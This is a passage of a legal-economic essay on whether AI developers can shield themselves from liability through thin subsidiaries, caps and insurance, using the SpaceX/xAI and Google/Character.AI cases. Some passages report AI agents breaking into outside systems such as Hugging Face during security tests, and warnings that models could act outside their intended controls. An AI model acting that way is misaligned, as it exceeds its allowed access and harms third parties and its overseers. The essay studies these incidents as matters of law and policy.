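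The events of the next few months look mostly like a change of name. Two weeks after Musk's post, MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) still described xAI as a subsidiary. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, records the February acquisition of X.AI Holdings and uses "SpaceX" to mean the parent and its subsidiaries together. Gizmodo (2026) reports that xAI's account on X announced the new name on 6 July.

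dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* (2026) reported that xAI had officially ceased to exist as a legal entity. It cited no state record of a dissolution, though, and its evidence was mainly the new name and logo. ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* passed on a report that the name had not yet appeared in official corporate filings. In August, when SpaceX published its first quarterly report as a listed company, The Primer Desk's account of it still had X.AI Holdings as a wholly owned subsidiary.

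SpaceX had therefore taken over the cost of xAI's borrowing by June, but there is no good evidence that it had taken on xAI's legal liabilities by August. Lawsuits in September did not make this clearer. *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (Katz, 2026) names X Corp and SpaceXAI, not SpaceX, as the companies that had sued Apple. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge refused to pause a proposed class action against Musk's AI company by women whom Grok had depicted in sexual situations.

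The amounts SpaceX has set aside for lawsuits also don't show which company would have to pay, because they come from consolidated accounts, like the ones White used. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) gives the total in August. The disputes include claims over privacy, patents and Grok's sexualised images, according to Swift's *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (2026).

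### What the separation was worth

Even if SpaceX never carries out Musk's plan, the announcement suggests that he placed little value on the legal separation only three months after the merger. By then, protection from xAI's liabilities was the only advantage that still depended on the separation, because the group had repaid the old loans and xAI's shareholders had already exchanged their shares.

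That protection is worth nothing unless the harm exceeds what xAI can pay. Suppose that after an accident xAI's assets would sell for $40bn, and that the rest of SpaceX would still be worth $500bn:

| Harm | Claimants collect if xAI is separate | Claimants collect if xAI is part of SpaceX | Saved by separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.354bn | $0.354bn | $0.354bn | Nothing |
| $40bn | $40bn | $40bn | Nothing |
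| $200bn | $40bn | $200bn | $160bn |

SpaceX can easily cover the losses it expects from lawsuits. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3bn in cash at the end of September, about 145 times the amount it set aside for them in August. On these figures, keeping xAI separate would save SpaceX money only after a catastrophe.

To keep that protection secure, SpaceX would also have to leave xAI's safety decisions to xAI. That would be hard, because few owners would give that much independence to a business that relies on them for so much money. According to The Primer Desk, the AI business lost $1.26bn in the June quarter and accounted for $15.8bn of the group's $18.4bn in capital spending. Musk, as SpaceX's chief executive, manages it as one of three divisions.

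So Musk may have valued closer integration more than protection against an unlikely disaster, or may not have considered liability at all. A post by one owner is weak evidence about what other AI developers would choose, particularly those with less money or more concern about a catastrophe. SpaceX could also divide the businesses again, though after Kerr-McGee's defeat it would be wise to do so before an accident.

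### Character.AI and Google

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that imitate fictional characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed chatbots at Google before leaving in 2021. In August 2024 Google rehired them, hired the company's research team and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Google says it owns no part of Character.AI. Futurism reported that by 2025 Shazeer was one of the people leading work on Google's Gemini model.

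Google gained Character.AI's people and technology without buying the company, so Character.AI kept its liabilities. Google avoided inheriting them, much like a buyer who takes only a company's machines and land, except that Character.AI stayed in business and could still be sued.

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Florida boy, died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, alleging that the design of the chatbots had led to his death. Because Setzer died six months before Google rehired the founders, the case against Google had to be based on what it had known and done earlier.

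Garcia alleged in her complaint that Google decided in 2021, before Character.AI existed, that the founders' chatbot technology was too dangerous to release, and that they left to release it themselves. Shazeer gave a more commercial explanation in a 2023 interview, saying that large companies thought launching anything fun was too risky for their brands. Garcia (2025) later cited Shazeer's interviews in her testimony to the U.S. Senate.

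The two explanations are compatible, because a company may fear for its brand when a product could hurt someone. If the allegation is true, a start-up with much less to lose took on a risk that a very rich company had declined. That would be troubling even if nobody had planned it. But engineers often leave a large company because it won't release their work, and their departure is not evidence that Google wanted to hide its assets from claimants. Character.AI looks more like the newcomers in van 't Veld and colleagues' model than like a workshop that a manufacturer has closed to escape liability.

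### What the court allowed

Google asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the claims against it. It said that it and Character.AI were entirely separate, and that it had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it. Since Google owned no shares, Garcia could not reach it by piercing the corporate veil, and relied mainly on two theories about Google's own conduct. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) explains the claim that Google made a component of the app, and Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, discusses the claim that it aided and abetted Character.AI:

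| Theory | What could make Google liable | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Component manufacturer | Supplying a defective part, or taking a substantial part in building a component into the app | Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and Character.AI developed the app on Google's architecture |
| Aiding and abetting | Knowing that Character.AI was doing wrong and giving it substantial help | Google knew of the danger from 2021 and later supplied cloud computing |

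On 21 May 2025, Conway allowed both theories to proceed. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the wrongful death claim survived. The defendants had also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbots' output, but Conway said they had failed to explain why words produced by a language model are speech, according to Brittain's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

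The founders remained defendants too. Limited liability does not excuse people from responsibility for harm they cause through their own actions. Garcia agreed in April to drop Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the case. That probably had little effect on how much she could collect, because Google itself could pay almost any judgment in such a case.

At this stage a judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would support a claim, so the ruling does not mean that Google would have lost at trial. Goldman points out that Conway could not consider what Google had done about its concerns after 2021, or what Character.AI had changed after its founders left Google. That evidence might have shown that Google reasonably believed the problem had been fixed, which would have weakened the aiding and abetting claim in particular.

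In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several similar suits by other families. They did not disclose the terms, so it is unknown how much, if anything, Google paid.

### Which company was better protected

SpaceX is better protected than Google was against claims over harm done before its deal with the AI company. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and did not automatically inherit earlier claims against it. Google owned no shares in Character.AI and had not yet licensed its technology when Setzer died. Google still had to defend itself because Garcia alleged that it had known about the danger and helped build the app.

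Google is probably safer from liability than SpaceX, at least for harm done after the Character.AI deal. It licenses Character.AI's technology, but it doesn't own the company or, by its own account, manage the app. SpaceX owns all of xAI, finances it and presents Grok as its own product, so a claimant could more easily argue that SpaceX itself caused the harm.

Google was vulnerable, as Allied was in the Kepone case, because there was evidence that it knew about the danger. Putting a hazardous product in someone else's company does not erase such evidence, and the more thoroughly a developer tests a model before handing it over, the more of it there will be. That could discourage testing, which would be bad for safety. The size of that risk depends on how much help a supplier must give before it shares the liability. Because Google settled, no appeal court decided whether providing technology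 and computing power to an AI company is enough.

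## Whether frontier AI work could be moved into a thin company

SpaceX and Google ended up separate from AI companies through deals they made for other reasons. A frontier developer could plan a separation more deliberately. It could put training in one company, put deployment in another, or give an independent firm access to its model and let that firm deal with the public. The choice affects what injured people could collect and whom else they would sue:

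| Thin company | Property claimants could reach | Who else they would sue | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training company that rents computers and passes the model to an affiliate | Cash, insurance, and fees the affiliate still owes | The parent and the affiliate | Their own part in training, testing or release |
| Deployment company that licenses the model from its parent | Cash, insurance, and customers' unpaid bills | The parent | Careless design or testing, or supplying a defective product |
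| Independent firm with access to the model | The firm's own property and insurance | The developer | Supplying a defective component, helping a wrongdoer, or carelessly trusting an unfit firm |

### Rented computers and movable models

A frontier developer owns much less that is hard to move than a chemical company with a plant it has spent decades building. Anthropic's models run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In August Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop more data centres and lease them to Anthropic. Funds run by Macquarie and the investor GIC will own it. OpenAI had no debt and only $46m of capital spending in a quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*).

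Someone who wins a judgment against a developer cannot seize computers that the developer only rents. Renting also lets a new company start training without buying equipment, as long as someone pays the rent. The finished model is a set of numbers, called weights, which a developer can license to another company or copy to that company's servers.

A frontier AI developer may hold a large amount of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock market filing, puts Anthropic's cash on hand at about $131bn. An owner planning to separate the hazardous work from the assets would mainly be deciding which company held the cash.

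### A training company

A training company would employ the researchers, train and test each model, and hand it to an affiliate that sold access and kept the income. People injured by an accident during training would have a claim against the training company, which would have enough cash to cover perhaps a few months' expenses.

A model may be worth far more than it cost to train. If the training company transferred it to an affiliate for less than its value and then couldn't pay its debts, a court could reverse the transfer as fraudulent. If the affiliate paid full value, the training company would hold that money until it paid it out to its owners.

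The affiliate could avoid both problems by owning the model from the start and paying the training company a fee for its work, since the training company would then have nothing valuable to transfer. Allied paid Life Science in much the same way to process materials that Allied owned.

A thin company that trained models would depend on its affiliate for almost all its money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7bn on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4bn on serving customers. With a similar split, the training company would bear about four-fifths of these costs but have no customers. This dependence is not an abuse in itself, but it would give the parent a strong reason to control the training company's spending.

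A thin company that handled only deployment would not contain liability for harm done during a developer's own tests, and such tests have already led to break-ins. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their models. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

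If a training company had run those tests, it would have been the obvious defendant. But claimants would also have asked who chose the safeguards and who configured the test network. If the parent's security staff did, the parent could be liable for its own conduct, as DTE's companies were at the Zug Island plant. To avoid that liability, the parent would have to leave such decisions to the training company's managers, which few parents would want to do.

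Even a company that isn't a parent can face this kind of claim. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a complaint filed against OpenAI in December 2025. The complaint alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board while knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short. If a court accepts that theory, a company that joins a safety board to reduce risk could share the liability.

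Training and deployment also overlap more than the design assumes. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its filing that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company adds that misaligned behaviour in this internal work could lead to models operating outside their intended controls. A group could put customers and training in different companies, but both companies would use the same model.

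### A deployment company

A deployment company would sign the customer contracts, run the service and pay its parent a royalty for the model. The royalty could take most of the profit. If it was a fair price for the model, claimants would find it hard to get those payments back. The licence would also be worth little to them, because the parent could forbid its transfer.

Of the three designs, this one probably protects the parent least against a claim by a stranger. The parent would still have trained the model, chosen its safeguards and tested it. If someone used the model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue the parent over how it did that work, without piercing the corporate veil. The design protects the parent more when the deployment company itself made the mistake, for example by ignoring reports that a customer was using the model for fraud.

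The parent might answer that nobody could have predicted or prevented what the model did. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law is weak in such cases, because a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer missed. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites Lord Reid, a judge on Britain's highest court, who said in 1951 that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all.

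Ramakrishnan seems right about how a court would approach this. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued that a model's dangerous misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In every case he found, the developer said it had taken reasonable care. The impossibility argument is particularly awkward for a parent with a thin deployment company, because the parent itself decided to license the model.

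He also proposes that when a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong for a human, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. At present, that person may have to prove what went wrong inside a parent company that holds nearly all the evidence.

### An independent firm with access to the model

If an independent firm did the work, it would share no ownership with the developer, so claimants would have to show that the developer itself had done something wrong, as Garcia tried to do with Google.

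A claimant could argue that the developer carelessly gave a dangerous model to a firm that was likely to misuse it, without having to show that the model was defective. This claim could matter a good deal because, according to Ramakrishnan, private access falls partly outside products liability, as do internal use of a model and storage of its weights. A claimant would then rely mostly on negligence.

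If the developer kept the weights and let the firm send requests to its servers, it would still be running the model, and its records could show what the model had done. If it handed over the weights, it would have fewer records to produce in court, but it would lose control of its most valuable product. The firm could copy the weights, lose them to a thief or remove the safeguards.

Ramakrishnan describes a similar incentive when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to use. Victims of an attack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used, so this kind of release can lower the developer's liability risk even though it is more dangerous. Under a negligence rule, the developer also risks a jury finding the release itself careless, a risk that strict liability does not add.

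A capable independent firm would also want a large share of the profit. Allied could hire Life Science cheaply, but a firm able to run a frontier model for millions of people would have more bargaining power. If its share of the profit made it rich, it would no longer be a thin company.

### What suppliers and customers would ask for

According to Kahn, Anthropic has cloud commitments of at least $475bn and total commitments of as much as $750bn, including chip leases. No supplier would accept commitments that large from a company with a few months' cash unless a richer party guaranteed them.

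One of Anthropic's subsidiaries already leases chips from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the subsidiary owes quarterly fees, which Anthropic covers by issuing up to $42bn of its own notes to Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach. Broadcom therefore becomes a creditor of Anthropic itself for the subsidiary's fees.

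Other deals have similar support. Forkast reports that special-purpose companies have taken on $71bn of debt to finance chips they lease to Anthropic, and that Broadcom backs the value of the chips behind about $30bn of that debt. In another deal, a $1.3bn letter of credit from J.P. Morgan makes up for the weak credit of a seven-month-old start-up. A new company with very little money can evidently take part in large computing deals if a stronger one supports it.

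A parent's guarantee makes a partition more expensive, but it does nothing for people the company injures. Suppose a training company has $2bn, owes its suppliers $50bn under contracts that its parent has guaranteed, and causes an accident that does $10bn of harm. If nobody has security, each creditor gets 2/60 of what it is owed:

| Creditor | Owed | From the training company | From the parent's guarantee | Unpaid |
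|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | $50bn | $1.67bn | $48.33bn | Nothing |
| Accident victims | $10bn | $0.33bn | Nothing | $9.67bn |

Without the supplier contracts, the victims would have received the whole $2bn. The nuclear insurers' guarantee letters helped the public by supporting payments to accident victims. A cloud provider wants its own bills paid and has no reason to ask for a guarantee that supports payments to victims.

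Business customers could do more to protect outsiders. They supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many can leave with little or no notice, so they have bargaining power. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A customer would want the rich parent to make that promise. If it covered claims by outsiders, an injured person could sue the customer, and the customer could recover the money from the parent. People injured by a hacker or by the developer's own tests would have no such customer to sue.

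Insurance would not cover the shortfall after a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its filing that insurers may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, perhaps even if the whole insurance industry combined its capacity. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover a $1.5bn copyright settlement, which is small compared with the harm described in the filing.

### The clause in SB 1047

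California's legislators expected AI companies to try this. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar disasters. The final bill told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable, each for the full amount, if two conditions were both true:

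- In setting up their corporate structure, the companies had taken steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
- As a result of those steps, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or a court order against the company.

Suppose a group trained a model through a company with $50m in assets, and the computing cost $1bn. SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the computing cost, or $100m here, for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30% for later ones. The company could not pay $100m, so the structure would frustrate recovery. The state would still have to show that the group had chosen the structure to avoid liability, and that doing so was unreasonable.

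Proving that a group kept a company separate to limit liability could be difficult. SpaceX had tax and lending reasons to keep xAI separate, and most groups could find similar reasons. Courts would also have had to interpret "unreasonably", because they have long treated limiting liability as a legitimate aim. The bill gave no figure, but a judge might have compared the company's money and insurance with the harm its owners could foresee.

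SB 1047's clause would still have filled a gap, because fraudulent transfer law does little against an owner who sets up a thin company years before an accident. The clause could have reached that owner because its application depended on how the owner had designed the structure.

It applied only to affiliates, so it would have covered the training and deployment companies but not an independent firm. Another clause might have mattered for the independent firm, because it voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability under the Act to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

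Only the state attorney general could have used the clause about corporate structure directly, because it applied to the part of the bill that let the attorney general sue for penalties and damages. A hospital suing on its own under ordinary tort law would still have had to pierce the corporate veil or prove that the parent was at fault.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, has no equivalent clause, and New York's RAISE Act appears to have none either. Ramakrishnan notes that both laws require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic behaviour by their models.

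SB 53 does address the use of subsidiaries to avoid its strictest duties. These apply to developers with annual revenue above $500m, including affiliates' revenue, so a training company with no customers would still be covered if its group's revenue was high enough. But penalties are capped at $1m per violation, which even a thin company could probably pay, so there is less need to hold its owners responsible for them. The law leaves compensation for a catastrophe to ordinary tort law.

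### LoPucki's proposal and the states moving the other way

Some states have made veil piercing harder. After the Texas Supreme Court relaxed the test in 1986, the legislature began tightening it in 1989. Texas law now makes an owner liable for most of a corporation's contract debts only if there was actual fraud, committed mainly for the owner's direct benefit. It also stops courts from holding owners liable because a company neglected formalities, such as keeping minutes.

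The fraud requirement covers claims connected with contracts, so it does not necessarily block a claim by a stranger injured by an AI model. The rule about formalities, however, applies to any debt. In Nevada, a judge, not a jury, decides whether to pierce the veil. The claimant must show that the owner and the company are inseparable and that treating them as separate would sanction fraud or promote a manifest injustice.

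Courts usually apply the veil-piercing law of the state where a company is registered, so an AI developer could train in California and register the training company in Nevada. Direct parent liability is harder to avoid this way because it depends on what the parent did.

*Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026) proposes a federal statute that would override these laws. Whoever controlled a company when it committed a wrongful act would be liable for the harm, and claimants would not have to show that the controller had abused the corporate form. This would go well beyond *Bestfoods*, which requires the parent to have run the plant itself. Claimants could usually collect through one lawsuit, whereas Hansmann and Kraakman's rule might require them to sue thousands of shareholders.

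Suppose a parent controls a training company that carelessly trains a model in 2027, and spins that company off in 2028. If the model causes a disaster in 2029, the former parent would still be liable under the timing rule because it was in control when the careless work took place.

LoPucki's proposed statute would also cover owners who move abroad, by requiring the ultimate owners of companies doing business in the United States to accept the authority of US courts. Anyone who left a judgment unpaid could no longer do business in the country. That would be a serious threat to an AI developer, because much of its revenue is likely to come from American customers.

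Under the proposal, liability requires actual control, not just the power to control. A parent might therefore argue that it did not control its training company, but this would be hard to believe if it chose the company's managers and approved the money for every training run. A developer might more easily escape liability for an independent firm, although LoPucki would also hold liable people who control a company without owning shares in it.

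Controller liability would work less well for a developer with no rich parent company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its seven co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. A separate trust can choose most of the board. Neither the special share nor the trust's shares carry any right to profits.

Under LoPucki's rule, a court would first have to decide whether the founders or the trust controlled Anthropic. Whoever was liable might have far too little money to pay for a catastrophe, and large investors without control would owe nothing. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, an investor with 12%, the maximum that Rijo reports for Amazon's stake, would owe $12bn of a $100bn shortfall. LoPucki's rule is better at stopping a rich parent from using a subsidiary to avoid liability, but Hansmann and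 Kraakman's raises more money when the developer itself cannot pay.

LoPucki supports the proposal with an estimate that the risks owners shift to others through limited liability cost the economy 20% of its output. The studies of chemical plants, oil wells and tankers do not come close to showing a loss that large. But evidence that protected subsidiaries take less care is enough to support making controllers pay, and Akey and Appel found good evidence that these subsidiaries do.

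### What negligence can do when a developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan thinks some misuse of frontier models could do enough damage to bankrupt even the richest developer. He gives the example of a developer with less than $1tn that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but a disaster would do $5tn of damage with the more profitable release and $1tn with the other. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and it would then owe nothing.

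A second example in the article has enough figures to test this. A catastrophe would do $200bn of harm, and the developer has $5bn. It can choose among three safety programmes, or have none. The last column adds a thin company with $100m:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Expected cost to a $5bn developer, strict liability | Expected cost to a $100m company, strict liability |
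|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $4,000m | $100m | $2m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $11m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50.5m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200.1m |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the $5bn developer chooses the basic one. Suppose instead that a court applies a negligence rule and excuses any developer with at least the advanced programme. The developer can then spend $50m on the advanced programme and owe nothing, which is less than the $60m it expects to lose with the basic one. The negligence rule therefore makes the developer safer, as Ramakrishnan says it should.

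But if the court demands the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200m and the developer goes back to the basic one, so the stricter standard produces less safety. Real juries are less predictable, and a developer with the advanced programme might still persuade one that it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan accepts that the incentive depends on how closely a court's idea of reasonable care follows the reduction in risk.

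A thin company with $100m would not buy even the basic programme under either rule, because its expected loss never exceeds $2m. A developer needs about $30bn at stake before it would choose the comprehensive programme under negligence, and $37.5bn under strict liability. A developer with the $131bn that Anthropic has on hand would choose it under both. If that developer could move the work into the thin company and keep itself clear of liability, it would have no financial reason to pay for any of the programmes.

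Ramakrishnan also expects a negligence rule to give a developer's lawyers more influence over its managers. The general counsel can tell them that careful testing may save the company from ruin, which is not true under strict liability. That argument is much weaker in a thin company, because the owners have little to lose whatever the jury decides.

Testing can also create evidence against the parent, which Ramakrishnan says can lead to larger awards and to punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. He considers this a serious weakness of relying on tort law, because society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. Strict liability would not remove the problem, since evidence of wrongdoing would still increase the damages.

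He concludes that lawsuits after the harm are not enough, and that government bodies or neutral outside experts need the power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks. Ringleb and Wiggins reached a similar view of hazardous industry in 1990. An inspector with that power could require a training company to run a test that its parent would prefer not to know about, even if the training company had little money.

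## A statutory cap compared with a limit the company makes for itself

Inspectors can make up for some of what lawsuits fail to do when a developer is too poor to pay. A legislature could also cap damages, so that a rich developer has less to gain from moving dangerous work into a thin company. A cap and a shortage of assets limit a payment in the same way. If an accident does harm h, the law caps damages at C, and the company has assets A and insurance I available for the claim, victims collect at most

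min(h, C, A + I),

the smallest of the three amounts. After a $1,000m accident under a $500m cap, an uninsured company with $100m still pays only $100m, so the cap makes no difference to its victims.

Lawmakers set the statutory cap (C), while owners decide how much the company holds in assets (A) and, unless the law requires cover, how much insurance it buys (I). For a company deciding whether to buy a precaution, a $300m cap has the same effect as having only $300m. But lawmakers set one cap for everybody, while owners can keep reducing a company's assets until it has almost nothing to lose. Victims of a rich company can also count on collecting up to the cap, whereas victims of a company with few assets get only what its owners left in it.

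A statutory cap is also easier to see than a limit a company makes for itself, because anyone can read it in the statute before an accident and object that it is too low. Few neighbours of a thinly capitalised company could work out what it owns, and its parent's consolidated accounts might hide the shortfall.

Courts can sometimes undo a limit that owners made for themselves. They can pierce the corporate veil, hold the parent liable for its own conduct or reverse a transfer of assets. Someone injured by a company with few assets in a rich group therefore has some chance of collecting in full. A cap takes that chance away, because a judge normally has to apply a valid cap even if the result seems unjust.

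### How a cap changes the decision to separate

The Shavell example can illustrate when a cap helps. A $4m precaution cuts the chance of $1,000m of harm from 2% to 1%. An integrated company with well over $1,000m in assets can move the operation into a thin company with $100m, at a cost of s, which might include higher interest, extra administration and less control over the work. The figures are invented, and the example assumes for now that no court undoes the separation.

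Without a cap, the integrated company buys the precaution and expects to pay $14m, while the thin company skips it and expects to pay $2m. The owners therefore separate if s is below $12m. With a $500m cap, the integrated company still buys the precaution, because it costs $4m and reduces expected liability by $5m (1% of $500m). The company's expected cost falls to $9m, so the owners separate only if s is below $7m. A $300m cap lowers that threshold to $4m, but the integrated company then does better to skip the precaution and expect to pay $6m.

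| Cost of separating | No cap | $500m cap | $300m cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $4m | Thin, no precaution, pays $100m | Thin, no precaution, pays $100m | Thin, no precaution, pays $100m |
| $4m to $7m | Thin, no precaution, pays $100m | Thin, no precaution, pays $100m | Integrated, no precaution, pays $300m |
| $7m to $12m | Thin, no precaution, pays $100m | Integrated, takes precaution, pays $500m | Integrated, no precaution, pays $300m |
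| Above $12m | Integrated, takes precaution, pays $1,000m | Integrated, takes precaution, pays $500m | Integrated, no precaution, pays $300m |

The $500m cap improves safety only if separating the hazardous work would cost between $7m and $12m. In that range, the cap halves the chance of an accident and gives victims five times as much if one happens. If separation costs less than $7m, the owners separate the work even with the cap. If it costs more than $12m, the company would have kept the work and taken the precaution without a cap, so the cap reduces what the victims of an accident receive by $500m without improving safety.

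The $300m cap never improves safety. Where separating costs between $4m and $12m, the cap gets victims $300m instead of $100m, because the company doesn't separate its hazardous work. Where separating costs more than $12m, the cap doubles the chance of an accident and cuts the payment to victims by $700m.

For caps between $400m and $1,000m, the owners separate if s is below

2 + 0.01C

million dollars. This threshold falls as the cap falls, but it cannot go below $6m without removing the company's reason to take the precaution. If the owners can separate for less than $6m, a cap alone cannot both keep the company together and make it careful.

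Lawmakers would also have to know what the precaution costs. If it cost $6m, society would still want the company to buy it, but a $500m cap would be too low to make the company do so. A frontier developer can take many precautions with different costs, so a cap low enough to influence its corporate structure would probably discourage some of them. In Ramakrishnan's example of a $200bn catastrophe, a rich developer under strict liability chooses the comprehensive safety programme if it has at least $37.5bn at stake. With a cap of $16.3bn, the present nuclear ceiling, it would instead choose the advanced programme, under which the catastrophe is five times as likely as under the comprehensive one.

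Separating hazardous work is probably a poor option for a frontier developer, because lenders would charge a company with few assets high rates and the parent would have to give up a lot of control. If most developers would stay integrated for these reasons, they belong in the bottom row of the table, where a cap does not improve safety.

### Adding compulsory cover

Suppose the law also requires whichever company runs the operation to hold $500m of insurance. An insurer that can check whether the company has taken the precaution charges a fair premium of $5m if it has and $10m if it hasn't. The thin company's own $100m is available on top of the policy.

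| Rule | Integrated company's expected cost | Thin company's expected cost | Owners separate if s is below | Does the thin company take the precaution? | Victims collect from the thin company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap or cover | $14m | $2m | $12m | No | $100m |
| $500m cap only | $9m | $2m | $7m | No | $100m |
| $500m cover only | $14m | $10m | $4m | Yes | $600m |
| $500m cap and $500m cover | $9m | $9m | Never worthwhile | Yes | $500m |

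With insurance cover alone, the thin company spends $4m on the precaution and $5m on the premium, and expects to lose $1m of its own money, for a total of $10m. Skipping the precaution would raise the total to $12m, so whoever runs the operation takes it. Lawmakers don't need to know what it would cost the owners to separate the hazardous work from their other assets.

Adding the cap removes the remaining $4m gain from separating, but this matters less now that the thin company is just as careful as the integrated one. The cap also reduces what victims can collect, from $1,000m to $500m if the company is integrated and from $600m to $500m if it is thin. In this example, adding a cap to good compulsory cover makes victims worse off without reducing accidents.

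A statutory cap does more harm when the insurer can't tell which companies have taken the precaution. Without a cap, a rich company has $500m of its own money at risk above the policy, so it takes the precaution. Once lawmakers cap liability at $500m, the policy covers all of a company's liability, and even a rich company has no financial reason to take the precaution.

A lot therefore depends on whether insurers can judge how safe a frontier developer is. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* uses car insurance as a model. Nearly every US state requires it, and insurers have a strong incentive to price risk accurately because they pay the claims. But there are no records of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of crashes that car insurers have on record. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests that the federal government require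 insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. That would make insurers' assumptions explicit, but it would not show whether those assumptions were right.

An employee of a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, writing for LawAI, leaves open whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely use legal manoeuvres to shield their customers.

### Whether solvent firms need a cap

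Supporters of caps can argue that unlimited liability drives out rich, careful firms and leaves the work to firms that cannot pay damages. The tanker trade association said this in 1989, and some later events seemed to support the claim. Van ’t Veld and colleagues describe newspaper reports that the Danish group A.P. Moeller, which owned one of the largest independent tanker fleets, planned to reduce its oil shipments to the United States. Other big shippers moved oil into small "ferry" ships for the last part of the voyage to keep expensive tankers out of US waters. Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in the US trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991.

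The rise in single-ship ownership is the best of this evidence, but it covers 11 years, and Congress raised the cap only in August 1990. Most of the increase may have come before then, under the old cap. Brooks also found that the large oil companies increased their share of domestic shipments and of the US fleet. And American reactor owners divided their assets even though their liability was capped.

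The usual reply is that mandatory insurance or bonding can keep solvent firms running the hazardous work without a cap. Boomhower's study of Texas wells supports this, since many leases moved to larger firms once every operator had to post a bond. A bond or insurance policy removes the price advantage that a company with few assets has over a wealthy one. A cap removes it only if the cap is low enough to weaken the wealthy company's incentive to take care as well.

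The better argument for a cap is that no insurer can promise an unlimited amount, and a parent company can more easily guarantee a fixed sum. But a law can require a fixed amount of cover and leave the company liable for anything above it, as states do with car owners. A cap is necessary only if firms would otherwise refuse to do the work. That was a real concern for nuclear power in the 1950s, but it is less plausible for frontier AI, because developers have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars without a cap.

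Lawmakers may still offer a liability cap to get the industry to accept compulsory insurance. This could be a good bargain for victims if the alternative was uncapped liability for companies with no assets, but a poor one if rich developers would have stayed liable anyway.

### Channeling liability to a thin company

Channeling can spare victims a long argument about which company was at fault. It works for US reactors because parties other than the operator also provide money to pay claims. If an AI law channeled all claims to the company operating a model but didn't require insurance or other financial cover, a group could choose a company with few assets as the operator, and the law would protect its rich parent from claims.

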